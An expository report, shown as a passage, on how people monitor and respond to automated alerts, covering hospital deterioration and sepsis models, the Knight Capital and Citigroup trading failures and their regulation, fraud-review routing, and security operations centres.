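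*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier studies with similarly mixed results. In 292 Australian hospitals, death rates were already falling before the response system began and kept falling afterwards, with some extra improvement among low-risk patients. Kollef and others ran a randomised trial of computer-generated alerts. Patients whose alerts reached clinicians went home sooner, but they were no less likely to die in hospital or need intensive care. Bedoya and others studied an automated version of the NEWS score and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Ward nurses largely ignored the score, so a more accurate one might not have helped.

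### From score to bedside at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, designed its alert and the response to it together. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to 649,418 hospital stays. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, mental state, existing illnesses and time in hospital, and raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

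In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on their own screens. As Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, explain, Kaiser then removed the scores from those screens and placed a remote nurse between the software and the hospital. An alert now passes through five steps:

1. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart.
2. If the chart supports the alert, the remote nurse calls the hospital's rapid response nurse, and they review the case together.
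3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician.
4. The physician decides what to do, which may include a move to intensive care or an urgent palliative care consultation.
5. The remote nurse checks the record later to make sure that the hospital followed the procedure.

The rapid response nurse has no regular patients, and so doesn't have the competing work that made people neglect automation in the complacency experiments. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Kaiser found that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time nurses for this role. At 40 hours a week each, 4.2 nurses cover all 168 hours of the week with one nurse on duty at a time, with no allowance for holidays or sickness.

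The nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient and act. This limit suits a system that predicts deterioration up to 12 hours ahead, but it would have been far too long for the man in the invented case, who went into shock less than two hours after the first signs of infection. A patient who collapses within minutes still needs the emergency team.

Kaiser hid the scores from ward nurses to prevent alarm fatigue. This may also have reduced omission errors, because nurses who never see a low score cannot be reassured by it, though they may still be reassured when nobody calls.

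### The daily load in a 350-bed hospital

At the 8% threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A hospital with 350 ward patients would get ten alerts a day.

This seems inconsistent with Paulson and colleagues' figure of about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or two per hospital per day. Kaiser's hospitals probably have few eligible patients at a time. Escobar and colleagues counted about 153,000 eligible stays a year at 19 hospitals, averaging 3.5 days each. That makes about 77 patients per hospital at any time, who would generate 2.2 alerts a day. A 350-bed hospital would also get fewer than ten alerts a day if some of its beds were empty or held intensive care patients, whom the system does not score.

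If the rapid response nurse gets ten alerts a day and spends an hour on each, she is busy 42% of the time, and a new alert waits an average of 43 minutes by the earlier queue formula. If the hospital lowered the threshold until it had 20 alerts a day, the average wait would be five hours, two hours over the limit.

About 3% of the stays that the developers used to build the model included a deterioration. A hospital with 350 patients who stay an average of 3.5 days admits 100 people a day, and at that rate about three of them will deteriorate. The model's sensitivity is 49%, so it flags about half of these patients and misses about three every two days. In about one alert in seven, the patient does deteriorate.

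Only the ward staff can catch the patients the model misses. Suppose that without the system they would notice 60% of deteriorations in time. If they stay equally watchful, the hospital catches the 49% that the model flags and 60% of the rest, for a total of 80%. If they come to rely on the alerts and notice only 22% of the rest, the total falls to 60%, the same as without the system. Even watchful staff would probably notice fewer than 60% of the patients the model misses, because those patients are probably harder to spot than the others. They are also rare, at fewer than one in 200 unflagged patients a day, and people tend to miss rare targets.

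### What happened to the patients

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared two groups of hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold: 15,487 at hospitals where the programme was running and 28,462 at hospitals where it had not yet started. For the second group, they used the records to calculate afterwards when an alert would have sounded.

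Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died at active hospitals and 20.4% at the others. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower at active hospitals (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients who reached the alert threshold. These figures cover all patients who reached the threshold, including any whose alerts the remote nurse set aside, so they measure the effect of the software and staff together.

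Because the hospitals started the programme at different times, researchers can compare each hospital with its own past, and active hospitals with those that had not yet started on the same date. These comparisons rule out lasting differences between hospitals and trends shared by all of them as explanations for the result. They do not rule out another improvement that happened to reach a hospital at the same time as the programme. A random order would have made such coincidences less likely, but Kaiser randomised only the order of the first three hospitals. It ordered the other 16 by geography and convenience because it had few teams to introduce the programme.

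The analysis also counted patients with missing or incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up ended with the study in February 2019, when all 19 hospitals were active, this would have slightly favoured the programme.

Along with the model, the programme gave hospitals standard procedures, staff training, a rapid response nurse at all hours and access to palliative care seven days a week. Escobar and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave, so it is unclear what staff did differently. They also could not rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture.

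Patients who never reached the alert threshold had a 6% lower risk of admission to intensive care after the programme started (relative risk 0.94, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99), although their risk of death did not clearly change. Alerts cannot have caused this directly, because these patients had none. The rapid response nurses may have helped, since they also visited high-risk patients on their own initiative, or the hospitals may have been changing in other ways. The programme as a whole probably saved lives, but the study gives little reason to expect the same from a hospital that buys a model without the rest of the programme.

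### Three sepsis systems

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target for alerts because early antibiotics can save the patient. As in Kaiser's system, rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital monitor the output of the hospital's Sepsis Watch software and phone the emergency doctors. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Sepsis Watch model could predict sepsis a median of five hours ahead.

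That lead time does not show whether patients did better. *From Sentiment to Signal* draws lessons from a deep-learning sepsis platform that appears to be Duke's Sepsis Watch. Most of the effort went into defining roles, training staff and winning support rather than building the model. Clinicians came to trust the system because they had seen it make correct predictions, not because anyone had explained the model. The main obstacles were poor communication between professional groups and gaps in their understanding of each other's work.

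The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) instead asks the treating clinician to confirm each alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at five hospitals that monitored 590,736 patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged. According to Al-Juhani and colleagues, patients whose clinicians dealt with the alert promptly got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner and had better outcomes.

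But clinicians, not random assignment, determined which alerts got a prompt response. They may have responded fastest to the most obvious cases, or on shifts with enough staff, and those patients might have done better even without an alert. The study is therefore stronger evidence that prompt responses matter than that TREWS itself saves lives. The confirmations also record how often clinicians disagree with the AI.

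Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of electronic health records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that when researchers tested the model at an academic hospital that had not developed it, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Its discrimination score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

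The Epic model alerted on 18% of stays and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Alerting on the same share of stays at random would have caught 18%, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. In the Kaiser study, 8% of stays reached the alert threshold and the model's sensitivity was 49%, about six times what chance would give. The comparison favors the Kaiser model, because its developers built it on Kaiser's own patients and the two systems predict different things. Still, a response team could not have made up for the Epic model's misses by answering its alerts faster.

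Poor performance in a new hospital is a general problem. Al-Juhani and colleagues cite another sepsis model whose discrimination fell from 0.86 at its development site to 0.76 elsewhere. Such software can be unreliable from the first day a hospital uses it, with no sudden malfunction for staff to notice.

### An alert built on nurses' concern

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, but find it hard to justify their worry to a doctor. A worried nurse checks the patient more often than the routine requires, and each check adds a time-stamped entry to the records. A system called CONCERN estimates the patient's risk largely from the pattern of these entries and shows it on a display.

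Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested how much the charting pattern adds to vital signs. They used records from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead:

| Information used | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and level of consciousness | 24% | 12% |
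| How often nurses made entries | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Combining the two more than doubled the PPV of the vital-signs score and slightly raised its sensitivity, as one would expect if nurses notice things the measurements leave out. However, the combination still missed most patients who deteriorated, and intensive care nurses watch patients far more closely than ward nurses do.

A system of this kind also depends on the nurses' vigilance that it is supposed to support. If ward nurses trusted the display and checked patients less, they would no longer make the entries that reveal their concern, and the software would miss more patients. Wan and colleagues did not test for this.

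### Randomised trials

Random assignment is the best protection against the explanations that weaken the Kaiser and TREWS results. Trials have so far given mixed answers:

| System | What staff received | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts (Kollef and others) | Alerts from a computer model | Shorter stays, no change in hospital deaths or intensive care admissions | Escobar and colleagues |
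| CoMET | A display of risk, with no prescribed action | No improvement in patient outcomes | Kim and colleagues |
| CONCERN | A display based partly on nurses' charting | 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays | Wan and colleagues |
| Emergency sepsis flag, 598 patients | A flag, plus an automatic message to a pharmacist | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5 | Taj and colleagues |
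| Emergency sepsis alert | A real-time alert | 68% of patients given antibiotics within an hour instead of 60% | Al-Juhani and colleagues |

CONCERN's 2025 result is the most impressive. The risk of death fell by more than a third, about twice as much as at Kaiser, and the researchers randomised whole hospital units. But Kim and colleagues note that the trial took place largely where the developers had built the system, and Wan and colleagues say that training and display design may have contributed to the result.

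Taj and colleagues reviewed nine live deployments of medical AI, six of them randomised, and concluded that benefit seems to depend as much on how staff receive and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. This fits two of the results: CoMET's passive display failed, and the sepsis flag that also alerted a pharmacist succeeded. CONCERN fits less well, since it also relied on a display. None of these trials tested the idea directly by giving every hospital the same alerts and randomising who receives them.

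VITAL-MD, a trial in four South Korean hospitals, changed the model and kept the team the same. Its software, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. As at Kaiser, the hospitals switched from their usual scores one after another, but in random order. Each hospital chose an alert threshold that would produce about as many alerts as before, and none added staff or required staff to respond to alerts. Any improvement should therefore come from better alerts.

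The trial stopped recruiting in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027. They sized it to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among flagged patients, from 6.7% to about 4%. If the real effect is closer to the 16% fall in deaths seen at Kaiser, the trial could easily miss it. The company that makes DeepCARS employs at least one of the researchers. Kim and colleagues also considered two more hospitals but excluded them because they had closed their rapid response systems for lack of money and so had no team to respond to alerts.

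Evidence on how AI devices affect patient outcomes is rare across medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI devices by 5 December 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that makers or users had evaluated only three of them on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

### Who watches the model after launch

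Once an alert system is running, a hospital has to monitor both the model and how staff respond to alerts. Kaiser's remote nurses monitor the response. AHRQ reports that rapid response nurses met the three-hour rule more than 90% of the time, based on whether they had entered a standard phrase in the patient's record. This measures whether they documented an assessment in time, but not the quality of the assessment. Kaiser also has a permanent oversight committee, which shares data between hospitals and looks for improvements.

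Many hospitals seem to have less than this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because the studies may have left out arrangements that existed, and Kaiser's committee is a counterexample. It is still a bad sign that 12 research teams either had nothing to report or did not think it worth reporting.

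*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites similar results from a larger, national sample of US hospitals. In that sample, 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift.

Part of the problem is that nobody is clearly responsible. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and includes the Epic Sepsis Model among her cases. The supplier can correct the model but does not treat the patients, and the ward staff who do cannot inspect it. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

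A deterioration model is hard to monitor, even when a hospital assigns someone to do it, because successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help and the model flags 49 of them. If treatment prevents a third of those 49 deteriorations, about 33 flagged patients and all 51 unflagged patients still deteriorate. The model's sensitivity then appears to drop from 49% to 39%, although the model has not changed. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the training data would label some patients who had been in serious danger as safe.

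Kaiser's model counts an unplanned move to intensive care as a deterioration, so the hospital's records may also show a false alert as correct if the alert leads a doctor to move a patient who would have recovered on the ward.

Hospitals also have little guidance on how large a change should worry them. The same framework paper describes a COVID-19 model whose discrimination averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. An alarm set to go off at every drop of 0.03 would have sounded even though there was no lasting decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action, especially when confirmed outcomes arrive late or rarely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds that the best evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies in rich countries, mostly in radiology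 and similar services.

The number of alerts is easier to monitor, especially for a central team. If alerts arrive at random, a Kaiser hospital that averages about two a day will have none on about one day in eight, so a day without alerts is weak evidence of a failure. The remote nurses receive about 44 a day from all 21 hospitals. Only about one four-hour period in 1,500 would pass without an alert by chance, so they could recognise a complete failure within one shift.

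A fault at a single hospital would reduce the remote nurses' alert total only from 44 to 42. Even if they counted each hospital's alerts separately, they would need about three days without an alert from that hospital to be reasonably sure there was a fault.

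## Trading and fraud teams in finance

Kaiser's nurses have three hours to respond to an alert, but a trading firm can lose millions of dollars in a minute. People who review suspected fraud or money laundering work more slowly, through a queue of cases, and a wrong decision usually costs the bank more than a ten-minute delay.

The UK's rules on algorithmic trading, which it inherited from the EU, allow for both tempos. Software must alert staff to unexpected activity by a trading algorithm within five seconds. For suspected market manipulation, which staff investigate case by case, the FCA Handbook's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) lets alerts arrive at the start of the next trading day. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the UK's financial markets.)

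Regulators have published detailed accounts of two fast-moving trading failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. In both, conventional software, not machine learning, carried out instructions that nobody at the firm intended, and people had to notice and stop it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) recounts that a technician missed one server and that no second technician checked the work. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to this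 code when an order was complete, and had not retested the code afterwards.

The first warnings came at 8.01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. By the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old code by its name. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

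When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. An SEC press release (2013) gives the figure as more than 4 million orders, rather than trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic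 stop at the limit would have triggered within the first second.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause and tested their guesses while the router kept trading, losing $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code on those servers started sending unwanted orders too. The engineers at the internet company described earlier also began with a wrong guess, but theirs did little harm.

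### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the trader created a $444 billion basket of shares, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

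The system's next defence was a set of limits, enforced by hard blocks, which are automatic stops the user cannot override, and soft blocks, which are warnings the user can dismiss. At 8.56 the system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data.

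The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed a total of about $196 billion. Hard blocks had already removed $248 billion. Another check rejected $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day.

| Time | What happened | How people responded |
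|---|---|---|
| 8.48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own algorithmic orders goes on planned leave | A desk that normally monitors clients' orders takes over |
| 8.56 | Selling starts, and 284 alerts appear within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million | The covering desk does not escalate them |
| By about 9.02 | A European share index falls just over 4% | The covering desk phones other trading desks and checks the news for a cause |
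| 9.07 | The trader opens a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking | The trader sees a large and growing short position and finds the error |
| 9.10 | Sales reach $1.4 billion | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 9.31 | A separate controls team emails the covering desk about the incident | Nobody replies, and the team follows up four hours later |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. The trader found the error, which neither monitoring team had found, while checking something else.

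The covering desk had the best chance to stop the sale early. Selling averaged about $100 million a minute, so if the desk had got the order cancelled by 8.58, the firm would have sold only about a tenth as much. The desk's screen showed that the 284 alerts came from one trader. But the desk was busy with clients' questions about the falling market, and it looked for a cause elsewhere in the market and did not at first connect the fall with an order from its own firm.

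The controls team saw much less. Automatic controls suspended many of the algorithm's orders as it ran, and 234 of the resulting alerts should have reached the team. Its monitoring software filtered out 226 of them, and those alerts covered most of the money involved.

Citigroup had earlier evidence that its monitoring was weak. In May 2018, the desk that later provided the cover saw that an exchange had rejected a client's large purchase, and it resubmitted part of the order. The desk did not see the rejection of the matching sale until after the auction closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The PRA found that the software did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff dealt with them one after another.

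Citigroup had also weakened a control that suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. It raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 incident. The exclusions in security detection rules similarly tended to stay in place.

### Machines to stop, people to diagnose and restart

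Citigroup's automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion available for sale was more than 400 times the intended order. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

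A hard block works however tired or distracted staff are, but it has to be loose enough to let legitimate trades through. The new limit is 69 times the size of the order the trader meant to place, so on its own it would not stop an order 50 times too large. Citigroup also cut its limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million, which should catch some of these smaller errors. Staff and soft blocks have to catch the rest, though soft blocks help only if someone reads them.

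Once orders have gone out, a firm needs a kill switch, which cancels every unfilled order. Someone has to decide when to use it, and Knight's staff tried to find the fault first. Suppose stopping a healthy system costs $1 million in delayed business, a runaway system loses $10 million a minute, and diagnosis takes 20 minutes. Stopping before diagnosis prevents a $200 million loss if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.5%. A firm could therefore sensibly accept automatic stops with a positive predictive value of only 1%. But staff who had seen 99 false stops for every real one might begin restarting the system without investigating.

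A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, people would still have had to find the faulty server, decide how to sell the unwanted shares and judge when it was safe to reconnect. These decisions depend on knowledge of the firm and the market, and are much easier once losses have stopped growing.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and the US

EU and UK rules divide the work in a similar way. Both come from a 2017 EU regulation known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. In the FCA Handbook version, firms must automatically block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. They must also be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately and identify the algorithm and trader responsible for each order.

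After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must also switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a firm's controls block an order, the firm may still submit it only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its trading in real time, and so must a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Citigroup formally had additional monitors, but the experiments on pairs of operators suggest that a second monitor adds little if each monitor sees only part of the evidence or expects someone else to act.

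The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is less specific. As the SEC explains in the Knight order, brokers need controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

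In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how it thinks national regulators should apply the EU rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but several of its points address weaknesses like those at Knight and Citigroup:

- A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block.
- Dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order's details again.
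- Several soft blocks in quick succession should alert the people monitoring trading in real time.
- Firms should check the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends against the size of the original order, to catch a program stuck in a loop.
- An IT department does not count as an independent monitor, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

Retyping the order might have helped the Citigroup trader, who could have noticed while entering 58 million a second time that it was in the wrong box. But a trader who retypes orders dozens of times a day may start to do it automatically, and ESMA gives no evidence on how well retyping works.

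### What changes when an AI chooses the trades

ESMA notes that some firms now use deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then turn these signals into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to account for this when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change in a model's behaviour, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model.

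The AI Act's human oversight requirement does not currently cover AI trading systems because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year. The monitoring duties in the trading rules still apply. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

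Hard blocks cannot detect every AI malfunction. Knight's and Citigroup's orders were abnormal in number or size, but a faulty model can make bad trades with orders of normal size at normal prices. Suppose 52% of a model's trades normally make money and a fault lowers this to 48%. With a threshold that allows at most one false alarm per million trades on average, the CUSUM test described earlier would need about 4,300 trades to detect the change. At one trade a second, that takes 72 minutes. A limit on total losses could stop the model sooner if the bad trades lost a lot of money. Knight had such automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router that failed.

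The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At some firms, however, compliance staff did not understand these controls well, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. The review did not assess AI separately. It calls for testing to keep pace with technology, which will be difficult for firms that lack a good technical understanding of how their algorithms were developed.

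The FCA also found a problem in slower-paced work, where a few staff at some firms had to investigate a large number of market-abuse alerts. Fraud teams are short of reviewers too, and have to choose which cases a person should see.

### Sending the right cases to fraud reviewers

Fraud teams can choose which payments to review more effectively if they consider how much money is at stake and whether a reviewer is likely to do better than the software, as well as the fraud score. Simply sending reviewers the payments with the highest scores can waste their time, because a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent may need no review.

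Researchers call a system that learns when to pass a case to a person "learning to defer", a term from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*. Such a system estimates two costs for each case: the expected cost if the software decides, and the expected cost if a person decides. With limited staff, the aim is to minimise

*total cost = software's cost on the cases it keeps + reviewers' cost on the cases they receive*

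subject to the constraint

*number of cases sent to reviewers ≤ number of reviews available*

If all reviews take equally long, the solution is to rank cases by how much a review would save and send reviewers the top ones until they are fully occupied or the next review would save nothing.

Suppose a bank has five suspicious payments but time to review only two. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs its full value, and blocking a genuine one costs $50 in lost business and goodwill. The software allows or blocks a payment, depending on which has the lower expected cost. Reviewers wrongly block 10% of genuine payments, and the share of frauds they recognise depends on the type of payment.

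| Payment | Chance of fraud | Frauds reviewers recognise | Expected cost if software decides | Expected cost if reviewed | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $100 | 90% | 90% | $5.00 (block) | $9.50 | −$4.50 |
| B: $2,000 | 2% | 80% | $40.00 (allow) | $12.90 | $27.10 |
| C: $5,000 | 1% | 10% | $49.50 (block) | $49.95 | −$0.45 |
| D: $60 | 45% | 90% | $27.00 (allow) | $5.45 | $21.55 |
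| E: $300 | 5% | 90% | $15.00 (allow) | $6.25 | $8.75 |

If the software allowed payment B, the expected loss would be 2% of $2,000, or $40. A reviewer would miss a fifth of the frauds, at an expected cost of $8, and wrongly block a tenth of the genuine payments, at an expected cost of $4.90.

The best choice is to review B and D, which lowers the total expected cost from $136.50 to $87.85. Reviewing the two payments with the highest scores, A and D, lowers it only to $119.45, because software handles A better than a person would. Reviewing B and C, the two payments with the highest expected costs when software decides, lowers it to $109.85. C has the highest expected cost of all, but reviewers rarely recognise that type of fraud, so reviewing it saves less than reviewing D.

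The table also shows that adding staff for a third review would save $8.75, so the bank should pay for it only if it costs less than that. A fourth review would save nothing.

The bank has to estimate how accurate its reviewers are. It can use their past decisions, but these cover only the cases that an earlier system sent for review. The bank may also never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine. Anti-money-laundering teams get even less feedback, since they report their suspicions to the authorities and often do not hear what happened next.

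Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method for teams whose members have different strengths and workload limits. It needs only one reviewer's past decision on each case. In simulated fraud detection, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The nine analysts in each team were also simulated, so the result does not show how real analysts would respond to the cases they received. Analysts may become less accurate if the system sends them only hard cases, or more lenient if almost every case in their queue is legitimate.

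Under this arrangement, an AI malfunction can both cause a bad decision and prevent a person from checking it. Suppose a fault makes the software report B's chance of fraud as 0.2% instead of 2%. The expected loss from allowing the payment is then only $4, less than the estimated $5.79 cost of a review, so the software allows the payment without one. A bank can reduce this risk by having people review some cases regardless of score. Similarly, some of the trading firms in the FCA review recheck a random sample of closed market-abuse alerts.

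### Do scores and explanations help fraud analysts?

When a case reaches an analyst, the bank must decide what information to show with it. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested three options with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally the data and score with an explanation of which details had raised or lowered the score. The study compared three popular methods of producing these explanations.

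Analysts were most accurate but slowest when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster and less accurate. The explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. This fits the earlier fact-checking experiment, in which people relied too much on the AI's verdict.

A later experiment casts doubt on the benefit of the explanations. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the fraud task under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the different conclusion probably reflects the changed design more than a difference in outlook. A bank should therefore test explanations on its own cases before paying for them.

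The first experiment also does not prove that a bank should hide the score. Suppose an analyst who sees only the data reviews six cases an hour and recognises 80% of the frauds among them, while one who also sees the score reviews 7.5 and recognises 72%. If every case is equally likely to be fraudulent, the second analyst catches 12.5% more fraud per hour. The bank gains from this extra speed when the queue is long, but if the queue is short enough for analysts to review every case either way, it does better to hide the score until they have decided.

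## Security operations teams

Organisations usually call the team that handles security alerts a security operations centre (SOC). Its analysts, like fraud reviewers, work through a queue of alerts about people trying to avoid detection. But while an alert waits, the intruder remains in the network and can reach more machines.

### From sensor to recovery

Writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Hubbard divides the work of a security operations centre into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the serious ones and responding. Sensors on laptops, servers and network equipment record log-ins, running programs and traffic. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers these records and raises an alert when they match a detection rule.

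Some cases start with people rather than software. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that alerts from laptops and other devices trigger a response at 86% of centres, and reports from ordinary users at 77%. At 63% of centres, analysts also act on what they find while "threat hunting", or searching for intruders without waiting for an alert.

A 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describes the human stages of alert handling at a university centre that employs students as first-line (tier-1) analysts. A student claims an alert, looks up the addresses and device involved, records the evidence, and either closes the alert as false or escalates it. Tier-2 analysts, who have access to more systems and know the network better, connect the alert with other events and decide on the response.

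During containment, staff keep the intrusion from spreading, for instance by disconnecting a laptop or suspending an account. During recovery, they remove the malicious software and return the machines to use.

A case can go wrong at each handover. Tier-2 analysts never see the cases tier 1 closes, and they start from tier 1's notes on the rest. A request to disconnect a machine can wait in another department's queue. During recovery, staff may clean the machine that raised the alert but miss others the intruder has reached.

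*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of security operations centres operate around the clock and that the most common team size is 2 to 10 people. Covering one post at all hours takes 4.2 full-time staff, so even a team of ten can keep only two people on duty at a time.

### An opponent who tries to look normal

Intruders, unlike deteriorating patients, try to hide the signs that operators monitor. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the thieves who stole card data from the US retailer Target disguised their software as a legitimate product and sent the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the day's traffic. Intruders can also disable a sensor so that it sends no alert.

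Analysts may wait months to learn whether they were right. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report's figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Until someone discovers an intrusion that analysts dismissed, the centre's records list it as harmless. An AI trained on those records learns to dismiss similar attacks, and a drift monitor that relies on the same records counts the AI's misses as correct answers.

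Containment can also do damage. Disconnecting the server behind a shop's tills stops sales, just as an attack would. One respondent to Boughton and Reid's survey of 58 professionals, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, recalled an AI that wrongly flagged a VIP for phishing and "caused chaos".

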